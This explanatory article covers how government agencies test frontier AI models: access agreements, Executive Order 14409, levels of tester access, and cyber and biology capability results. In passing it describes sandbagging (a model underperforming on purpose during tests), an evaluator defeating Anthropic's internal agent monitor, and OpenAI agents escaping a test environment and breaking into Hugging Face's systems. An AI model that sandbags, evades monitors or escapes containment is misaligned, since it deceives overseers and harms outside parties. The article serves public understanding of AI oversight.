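# How government agencies assess AI systems and how industry contributes expertise

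## What government assessment of AI is and who carries it out

Government assessment of AI is the work public bodies do to find out what an AI system can do, how it fails, and whether a particular use of it meets the rules. Specialist assessment began in 2023, when the United Kingdom and the United States each set up an institute to test the most capable models. Measurement laboratories, an intelligence agency, a European regulator, audit offices and purchasing departments now also take part. Companies build nearly all the systems being assessed and supply much of what assessors need, including the models, engineers' time, test questions and data.

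### Models, agents, safeguards and benchmarks

Most of the testing concerns language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more text, one small piece at a time. A model first learns from an enormous body of writing which pieces tend to follow which, and further training makes it answer questions and follow instructions. Its abilities come from this training and are not programmed by hand, so even the developer (the company that trains the model) has to test it to learn what it can do.

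An agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and software that feeds the result of each step back to the model so it can choose the next one. An agent can search a computer for a file, while a chatbot can only explain how to do it. The same model can do much better or worse at a task depending on how well the surrounding software is built.

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that developers add to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A model may be able to help with a cyberattack and still refuse, so testers usually want to know both what it could do and how hard it is to bypass its safeguards.

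A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls it "essentially a standardized test for AI". One common kind of task is the "capture the flag" challenge, which *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes. The tester hides a "flag", typically a short string of characters, on a target computer. The agent has to find a weakness, get in and bring the string back, and it solves the challenge only if the string matches. A program can check this, and the benchmark score is the percentage of challenges solved. Open questions, such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure, need a written marking guide and often a second language model to apply it, which introduces errors of its own.

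### Why governments run their own tests

Developers publish benchmark scores for their own models, usually on the day of release. When Britain announced its institute in 2023, critics argued that a government body might slow innovation or duplicate companies' work, according to Eastern Eye. The objection was fair, because a second set of tests is mostly an added expense if the companies' figures are accurate and complete.

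Two American reports from 2026 give some idea of how far developers' own figures can mislead. In April CAISI, the US testing centre now called CAISSI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to DeepSeek's figures, the model was about as capable as leading American models that were two months old. In the centre's tests, it performed like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old (CAISI, 2026).

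The difference between DeepSeek's results and the centre's came from the choice of tests, not from DeepSeek making up its numbers. The centre reproduced the company's score on one public set of science questions, partly to check that it was running the model properly. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark of software repairs, DeepSeek's model scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a software benchmark that the centre wrote and keeps private, the scores were 44% and 60%. DeepSeek's model may have been trained on the public tasks or very similar ones. But PortBench also tests a different skill, rewriting a program in another programming language, and the model may be worse at that. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right. The centre committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand, so it did not pick the ones on which the Chinese model looked weak.

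Omissions are harder for an outsider to notice. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released its model GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and placed its coding ability between two recent Anthropic models. It published no benchmark results on cyberattack ability, on safeguards, or on whether an attacker could hijack the model when it worked as an agent. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports tests of all three. It found that the model probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, and that it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. A government worried about cyberattacks would want to know this, but the developer had no obvious commercial reason to find out and publish it.

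Both reports concern Chinese companies, which the American centre has a specific mandate to scrutinise, so they show little about how much American developers' figures would change if tested the same way. The more general argument for government testing rests on incentives and information. The AI Security Institute points out that a tester with no stake in the product can choose which risks to examine, and that governments need to track abilities over time to prepare for them. A state body can also use secret information about who might misuse a model and how. This last point seems the hardest for a company to answer, because judging whether an ability is dangerous often requires knowledge of specific threats that governments will not share with a software firm.

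Governments also have a practical reason to have their own tests, because developers can tune models to any test that circulates widely, sometimes without intending to. Max Fenkell of Scale AI made this argument to FedScoop. His company has a commercial interest in it because it builds such tests, but the PortBench scores are at least consistent with what he said.

### Evaluating, auditing and buying

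Suppose a benefits office wants to offer claimants a chatbot. Public bodies could examine it in three ways, and a good result in one would be weak evidence of how it would do in the others.

In an evaluation, testers give tasks to the model underlying a chatbot and record how well it does them. They generally compare the results with those of other models or of people with a known level of skill, rather than with a pass mark. For example, GLM-5.2 solved about 39% of a set of 285 hard capture-the-flag challenges, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved about 71%. Much of this work is automated. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) defines an automated evaluation as a repeatable test that scores each item without direct human judgement.

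Such a measurement does not certify that a system is safe. The AI Security Institute considers the science too young for anyone to give confident assurances of safety, and hopes eventually to define in advance which results would count as crossing a danger threshold. In December 2025 it published a report on two years of its results. Ministers said in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the findings came from controlled tests and did not assess real-world risk. The measurement gives the benefits office even less assurance, because a careful evaluation of the model's hacking skills would not show whether it gives claimants the right advice about housing benefit.

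An audit would come closer to answering that question. Auditors examine the whole arrangement in use: the model, the instructions and data the office has given it, the staff who are supposed to catch its mistakes, and what happens when a claimant complains. They take their criteria from the law, government policy or the office's own commitments, and they use records and interviews as well as tests. They then give an opinion on whether the office met those criteria, usually with recommendations. An office with a mediocre model can do quite well in an audit if it knew the model's error rate and kept enough staff to correct the mistakes, but a lack of records can lead to a poor result even when the model is excellent.

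The distinction between a model and the system around it is also a problem for evaluators. Members of the international network of testing institutes agree that somebody should test whole systems, but the AI Security Institute said in its account of their San Diego discussions that how to do this is an open question.

A check before purchase is narrower and has a deadline. Buyers examine the product against their own requirements, such as price, security and accuracy on the kind of question their staff or customers will ask, and then decide to buy, to refuse, or to buy with conditions. Evaluation can inform this decision. NIST, the US measurement agency that includes CAISI, has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the federal government's central purchasing agency. Under it, CAISI supports testing at the procurement stage for USAi, a government AI platform.

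### The bodies that do the work

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025. According to the institute's *About* page, it has more than 100 technical staff, many of them from AI companies and universities, and tests leading models both before and after their public release. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) explains that its findings inform policy and talks with national security agencies, and that developers use them to strengthen safeguards. The institute is not a regulator. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) stresses that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill.

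CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the American counterpart, and its name has changed twice with shifts in political direction. The Biden administration set it up inside NIST as the US AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre went on testing models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), although observers had expected it to turn from safety to acceleration.

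The second renaming came from President Trump's dislike of the word "artificial" and had little to do with testing. On 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations that American documents would now speak of "Super Intelligence", and a week later he signed an order applying the change to the whole executive branch. Hendrix (2026) describes both events in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* By 28 October the centre had its current name.

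The centre's tasks barely changed. Its mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the Commerce Department's 2025 text almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is to be industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It compares American systems with those of adversaries, and checks the adversaries' systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour. It also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The same office therefore tests American companies' models, serves as their point of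 contact and argues their case overseas, which is an unusual combination for an examiner, though it need not bias any single test.

Other parts of government contribute to its work through a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which brings in experts from agencies including those for defence, energy, homeland security and health. According to NIST, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

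The rest of NIST has been measuring technology for longer than the centre has. NIST divides its AI work between the centre and its Information Technology Laboratory (NIST, 2026). In July 2026 the agency launched AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that grades models on data their makers do not have (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). The programme tests whether a system does a useful job well, which the security-focused institutes mostly do not assess.

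The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, handles classified assessment. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directed the NSA and two other parts of government to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models, as quoted in Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). The NSA applies the benchmark and decides which models are above a classified threshold and therefore count as "covered frontier models". The agency informs developers "as appropriate", according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

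The EU AI Office belongs to the European Commission and oversees the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models. It is therefore a statutory regulator, unlike CAISSI and UK AISI. Its Safety Unit also works on testing methods with the national institutes through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records that the network dropped "Safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego, when Britain became its coordinator. Its first joint guidance, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), is for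 outside evaluators who test models on behalf of governments and businesses.

National audit offices are much older than any of these bodies. The National Audit Office in Britain and the Government Accountability Office in the United States examine how departments spend money and run their programmes, and they report to the legislature. They examine AI when a department has bought or built it. Unlike UK AISI, they have a legal right to see the records of those they examine. However, those records are the department's, and the company that made the model may have given the department little information.

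## How agencies get access to the models they test

Anyone, including a government, can test a chatbot that is on sale by opening an account. To test a model before release, or with its safeguards removed, an agency needs the developer to supply it. CAISSI (formerly CAISI) and UK AISI cannot require developers to do this, so they rely on agreements. Much of what a test can find therefore depends on what the company agrees to provide.

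### The American agreements

The American centre made its first agreements in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after public release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's directives.

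The agreements cover joint research as well as testing. For national security tests, developers "frequently" supply reduced-safeguard models, which lack some or all of the usual refusals and filters. Testers want these because a criminal who bypasses the safeguards, or a spy who steals the model, will be able to use its abilities without being refused.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where testers can presumably use questions that draw on intelligence about real threats. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they give the centre regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading unreleased models.

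The announcement does not name the models in those 40 evaluations or give the time the centre had with each. Nor does it explain whether a developer can withdraw, which version of a model it must supply, or whether it has any say over what the centre publishes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic made no provision for public transparency about testing and did not include some frontier developers. The announcement's use of "frequently" also implies that developers sometimes supply only the ordinary version. An outsider cannot tell whether the centre tested a model for a month without safeguards or for a few days as a finished product.

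### Executive Order 14409

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026, opened a second route into unreleased models, for testing only their hacking ability. That spring, Anthropic had found that its model Claude Mythos could discover thousands of unknown weaknesses in widely used software. It delayed the model's release and gave a preview to about 150 organisations and people who work on cyber defence, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The order is intended to make Anthropic's improvised arrangement routine.

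It begins with the classified benchmark. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, had 60 days to design it and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The order does not define the "advanced cyber capabilities" the benchmark is meant to measure. WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, expects the definition to come from the classified process.

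The director of the NSA, an agency that also breaks into foreign networks, then decides which models are over the threshold, after consulting CISA and White House officials. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building will count, but the order sets no deadline for an answer. A company that disagrees with the decision has little basis for challenging it, because both the evidence and the standard are secret. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected in a post that Breaking Defense quotes: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." In practice, the NSA would struggle to run its benchmark on an unreleased model without the developer's help, so it probably can't force the label on a company until the model is on sale.

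A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", which may come well before the public release. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, and President Trump refused to sign it because he thought it might make American companies lose their lead. David Sacks, his AI adviser, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying new models. If he is right, testers get only as much time as a company's release schedule already allows.

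The government and the developer then choose the trusted partners together. The aim is for people who defend important systems to have a powerful hacking tool before attackers do. Elsewhere, the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those the government should help to get such tools.

Finally, the order rules out any reading of these provisions that would create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. WSGR Data Advisor notes that the President can still demand information from companies about abilities that affect national security, as the Biden administration did under the Defense Production Act. It also notes that the quoted sentence does not mention export controls, and that a model with the NSA's label would be a strong candidate for them.

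### The unpublished framework

The agencies finalized the details of the voluntary AI safety tests roughly on time. A White House official told Reuters on 3 August 2026 that they were final (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. The official did not explain what the government would measure or how it would report results.

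The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework that companies are supposed to join. The White House withheld the framework anyway, and an official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Only companies that take part will get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

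Public information about the framework comes mainly from people who attended White House briefings and then talked to reporters. According to attendees cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the 30 days, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log who did. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. Officials encouraged companies to send versions as close to the final one as possible, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to fix problems.

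The framework excludes open-weight models. This matters little for foreign models, since the American centre can download them on the day of release, as it can with the Chinese models it has assessed. But an American company could publish an open-weight model that no government tester had seen, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. The exclusion is therefore hard to justify on security grounds, though it fits the administration's wish not to burden open developers.

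The NSA's deputy director told an audience in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" models, but did not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner also asks whether the framework stops a company from sharing the same model with a foreign government, which would include sharing it with UK AISI.

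### The June restriction on Anthropic

On Friday 12 June, ten days after the President signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, against Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had to cut off any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). According to DW, that included Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company disabled both models for everybody late that evening.

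The government had acted because an unnamed company told officials that it could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and reach abilities like those of Mythos, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. Officials asked Anthropic to pause the release, and sent the letter when it did not. Anthropic said that nobody had told it why. It then examined the technique and concluded that the method amounted to asking the model to read code and point out the flaws, which other public models could also do. CAISI took part in the talks that followed. In *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), the company calls the affair a possible "misunderstanding". It accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in statute.

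The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had planned a public launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners and waited until July for approval to release it more widely.

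The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. It argues that OpenAI agreed to a request two weeks after watching what happened to a rival, and that every developer now negotiates with the same example in mind. The Center is a left-leaning policy group and a critic of the administration, but the sequence of events is not in dispute. The Center also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

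Nobody has shown that the government punished Anthropic for withholding a model from testers. The company had been under a testing agreement since 2024, and the dispute was about a release. The episode supports the narrower claim that a developer can probably still refuse to hand over a model but cannot count on being free to sell one, even if it has an agreement with the government's testers. That gives developers good reason to cooperate, which should improve the testers' access. But they also have reason to worry about what the testers will find, and the framework's unpublished terms do little to ease that worry.

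### Britain's goodwill and the EU's powers

Companies have given UK AISI access to their models without being ordered or threatened. The institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the London defence think tank RUSI. The government said in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek legislation on developers of the most powerful models, but the institute still cannot compel a company to share one.

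Access that depends on goodwill is uneven. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have given both UK AISI and the American centre several versions of their safety filters, with details of how the filters work, the scores they assign and their known weaknesses. A company would be reckless to share this with a tester it did not trust, and a regulator sending formal letters would be unlikely to get the same help as quickly.

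Under the AI Act, the EU AI Office can require the developer of a general-purpose model to supply documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a risk on a European scale, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, and for source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Act as adopted gave the Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. For models that were on the European market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

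These powers are strongest in a dispute over a model already on the market. The Act does not require the Office to test each new model before release, whereas China does test public chatbots before release. The American centre may well see more unreleased models through its agreements than the Office sees under the Act.

For testing before release, the EU relies mostly on outside evaluators that developers bring in. Companies can sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet the Act's requirements, and those that sign commit to giving these evaluators "appropriate" access. Under the code, 20 working days is a suitable minimum for most evaluations. The 30-day maximum in the American order is nearly the same length, at about 21 working days. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that gave outside evaluators more than 20 working days.

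### Levels of access

The Code does not define "appropriate", and Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper largely to fill that gap. They treat access to the model, information about it, and time as three separate things that a company can grant or limit. Researchers usually classify access to the model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Information from records and staff is separate from this, so a company could in principle open its files to a tester who has only black-box access.

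| Access | What the tester can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs. The developer may also supply a reduced-safeguard model, switch off filters, or show the reasoning the model writes before it answers. |
| Grey-box | Also see how probable the model considers each possible next piece of text, observe some of its internal activity, and train it further on the tester's own examples (fine-tuning). |
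| White-box | Also observe and alter all of its internal activity, and choose what further training should reward or penalise. |
| Records and staff | Read about the training data, the safeguards and the developer's own test results, and question the people responsible. |

An example shows how much testers can learn from each kind of access. Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could help someone with little training rescue a failed attempt to grow a dangerous virus. Its testers have 200 troubleshooting questions, of which trained virologists answer about 40% correctly. The scores that follow are invented.

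The testers start with the public version, which refuses 190 of the questions. They can conclude that the safeguards stop most of these questions as worded, but they have learned almost nothing about what the model knows.

Next the developer supplies a reduced-safeguard model, still with black-box access. It attempts every question and gets 25% right, which sets a lower bound on its ability. It may lack the knowledge to answer the rest, or the testers may have prompted it poorly. It may also be underperforming on purpose because it has recognised a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The model's written reasoning can help testers tell these explanations apart. If the model works out the correct step and then gives a wrong one, lack of knowledge isn't the cause. But written reasoning is an imperfect guide, because models don't always write down what led to an answer.

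With grey-box access, the testers can fine-tune the model on a few hundred solved biology problems, none of them about this virus. Its score rises to 55%. That little training is unlikely to have taught the model virology, which suggests that it already had most of the knowledge. Anyone who stole the model, or any customer the developer allowed to fine-tune it, could bring out that knowledge the same way.

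Access to the probabilities that a model assigns to each piece of text helps testers measure answers it gives only rarely. Suppose a model gives a full and correct answer to a dangerous question once in 10,000 attempts. Testers who ask 1,000 times have about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). If they can see the probabilities, they can write out the answer themselves and calculate the chance that the model would produce exactly those words by multiplying the probabilities of each successive piece of text. This method only covers wordings the testers have thought of, so it gives a lower limit on the chance of a full and correct answer.

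If the score had stayed at 25% after fine-tuning, testers with white-box access could look for knowledge that the model wasn't using. They could train a small program, called a probe, to detect from the model's internal activity whether it represents the right answer while writing a wrong one. They could also disturb that activity to see whether the model gives a better answer. If neither method found anything, they would have much firmer grounds for saying that the model lacks the ability. However, the evidence that such methods work comes from open-weight models. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box testing on a closed model.

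Records and staff help the testers judge whether the score is plausible. A score of 25% is believable if the developer removed most virology from the training data and can show how much slipped past its filters, but odd if it removed nothing. The developer's engineers may also have got 45% from the same model with better software around it. Staff can explain who at the company has access to the reduced-safeguard version and what happens when a monitor flags a suspicious conversation, which testers couldn't learn by questioning the model.

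Limited access therefore weakens the evidence from a low score, but not from a high one. A government can often show that a model is dangerous with black-box access and a few days of testing. To reassure the public, it needs far more from the company, and has to take the company's word for whatever it can't inspect. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, once had to settle for a statement from OpenAI that nothing in the company's internal results contradicted METR's findings. The statement is more useful than none, but readers can't check it.

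Extra access also takes time to use. In a week, testers can run questions they already have and find the obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests, build software to help the model do its best, or repeat a run that failed. Access to the probabilities can save some of this time, because testers need fewer attempts to get a precise estimate. But if a company opens its model a month early, the version tested may be quite different from the one it eventually sells.

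### The security risks of letting testers in

Most of the access that helps someone test a model would also help someone steal it. Hurel and colleagues tried to assess the risks through consultations and three workshops at the end of 2025. These involved 39 experts in all, including people from the frontier developers, and Google supported the project. The report's ratings of high, medium and low are expert judgements, which it describes as indicative. It covers private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators, but a government tester with the same kind of access creates many of the same risks.

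The experts rated even black-box access as a high risk for helping attackers bypass safeguards, and a medium risk for theft, because a rival can ask a model enormous numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. They rated read access to the internals as a high risk for theft, since anyone who copies the weights (the trained parameters) has the whole model. The ability to change the internals received the worst ratings overall, with high risks of tampering, bypassing safeguards and turning the model to harmful use. Access to training records carried a high risk of helping a competitor build something similar.

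Many of the report's cases did not involve outside testing, but one was similar to it. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers outside the company, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. This did not require a sophisticated attack, and many of the precautions in the report are correspondingly simple, such as logging who did what, screening staff, and having passwords expire and data destroyed when the work ends.

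Charnock and colleagues argue, by contrast, that companies could offer grey-box access now without significant security risk, even though it includes fine-tuning, one of the ways of changing a model that worried the RUSI group. The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Tampering is a serious danger if the tester can alter the model that customers use, but a tester who fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's own servers can't do that, and Hurel and colleagues themselves recommend keeping such work in an isolated environment. The copy may still be more dangerous than anything the company sells, and somebody has to guard or delete it. A reduced-safeguard model presents the same difficulty, because a dishonest tester could use it to plan an attack.

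Keeping the model on the developer's servers suits the developer much better than it suits an intelligence agency, which would have to send its secret questions to the company's computers. Some engineers hope to solve this with secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer that can run a test on a model without either owner seeing the other's material. The American centre has an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that works on such tools. For now, enclaves are awkward to use because all parties have to be online at the same time, and they would need to run large computations more efficiently. The alternative under the August framework is for the government to store the models itself, but the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

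### Testers inside the company

Developers can also limit what leaves their offices by having testers work on site. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose that independent evaluators work in a developer's offices with roughly the access of an employee who does similar work. The evaluators would use internal systems, read documents and talk to staff. The main reason is that some of the risk now arises inside the companies, where agents write code and run experiments long before the public sees the model. Evaluators who test the model through an outside connection can't tell whether anyone is watching those agents.

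There have been two trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. That is a lot for one person to find in three weeks, and it suggests that there were more.

The other trial followed an accident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating how the agents had behaved. Even on site, they could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

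Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has promised employee-like access too. Charnock and colleagues want the terms settled in advance. Evaluators would see whatever a comparable employee sees, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing any other request. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least quarterly. The company could remove sensitive details but not unwelcome findings, and the report would indicate whether the cuts affected its conclusions. Serious problems that the company left unresolved would go to its board or another oversight body.

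Companies have reasons to hesitate before letting evaluators work on site. Evaluators will come across trade secrets by accident, may find something that brings a lawsuit, and take up the time of engineers who are busy with the next model. To address these concerns, Charnock and colleagues propose supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and requiring them to wait before working for a competitor. They point out that other industries already have inspectors on site, including nuclear power, banking and meat production.

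In those industries, though, the inspectors typically work for the state and have a legal right to be there. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI came from private organisations by invitation, and the companies' promises do not include placing government testers in their offices. An agency might still learn a lot from the published reports. Charnock and colleagues also propose that particularly serious concerns go to a government body when a company's own oversight has failed to deal with them, but they expect this only as the practice matures.

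## What government testers look for in an AI model

A general-purpose model can go wrong in far more ways than a tester has time to check, so the security institutes concentrate on severe harms that a model might make easier or cause by itself: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and agents that act against their owners' wishes. They also test developers' defences against misuse. American testers also examine foreign models for censorship and propaganda. China's compulsory tests deal mainly with what a chatbot may say.

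Most of the published figures come from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It leaves out the names of models and companies, so readers can follow the trend but can't tell which developers did badly.

### Cyber capability

Governments worry that models will let unskilled criminals carry out attacks that used to need a trained hacker, and let skilled ones attack many more targets at once. Testers measure this mainly with automated tasks such as capture-the-flag challenges. UK AISI sorts its tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need to solve them. At the second level, "apprentice", models succeeded less than 9% of the time in late 2023, while the best models of 2025 succeeded about half the time. In 2025 the institute tested the first model to solve a task at the top level, which normally takes a specialist with ten years' experience.

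The institute also measures the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time the task would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* At the slower rate, tasks get nearly three times as long in a year, and at the faster rate nearly six times. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends. The institute doesn't yet know whether they mark a new, faster trend.

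These figures depend on the test conditions. The February estimate required a model to succeed 80% of the time and allowed it 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An attacker with more money could run the model for longer.

Real attacks also involve many steps, and a hacker who fails at one may never reach the next. To test models on such attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, networks of computers that imitate a target. In results published in December 2025, models could often capture the first of one range's nine flags but seldom the second or third. A few months later, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations.

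*That Mythos moment*, a commentary on the Mythos test by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that the simulated networks had no security team, no live monitoring and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that can complete such a test could probably break into a small, neglected network, but the result doesn't show whether a bank's security staff would catch it in the first hour.

The institute also measures how long similar abilities take to appear in open-weight models, which criminals can run without any company watching. In mid-2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap may be the most useful number for defenders, because it is roughly how long they have to fix weaknesses that the newest closed models can find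 before open-weight models can find them too.

### Biological and chemical knowledge

The main fear here is that a model could help someone with little training make a weapon that used to require a specialist. Testers can't ask people to try making one, so they break the problem into parts and test how much a model knows, whether it can plan an experiment, and whether it can fix one that has failed.

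To test models' knowledge of biology and chemistry, UK AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Specialists with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. Models first beat the biologists in early 2024. By 2025 the best model's biology score was about 60% higher than theirs, or roughly 61%.

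To test planning, the institute asks a model to write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. Language models then grade the protocol out of ten, and a score below five means it lacks something essential. The institute tried some of the protocols in a laboratory to check the grades. Models began to produce workable protocols in late 2024.

Models have done especially well at troubleshooting. Every frontier model the institute now tests beats human experts at it, the best by almost 90%. In mid-2025, models also began to outperform experts on questions that included photographs, such as a picture of a contaminated dish. This matters because beginners often can't describe what has gone wrong.

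The models could find the pieces of genetic sequence needed to design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) but struggled to put them together in the right order.

All these tests measure the model alone, but a beginner using it also has to think of the right question, recognise a good answer among bad ones, and do delicate work by hand. A model could score 90% on every test and still be of little use to someone without basic laboratory skills.

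### How an uplift study works

Uplift studies are meant to measure what people can do with a model's help. UK AISI defines them as comparisons between people who have a model and a control group with only the internet. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats them as randomised controlled trials, the design that doctors use to test new drugs. CAISSI published a first draft of the American guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November as Special Publication 2400-801, and is taking comments until 22 February.

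Researchers start by choosing participants who resemble the people they are worried about. For a study of amateurs, these might be adults with a degree but no laboratory training. The researchers then randomly assign each person to work with or without the model. If participants could choose, the most determined might pick the model, and their success would make it look more useful than it is.

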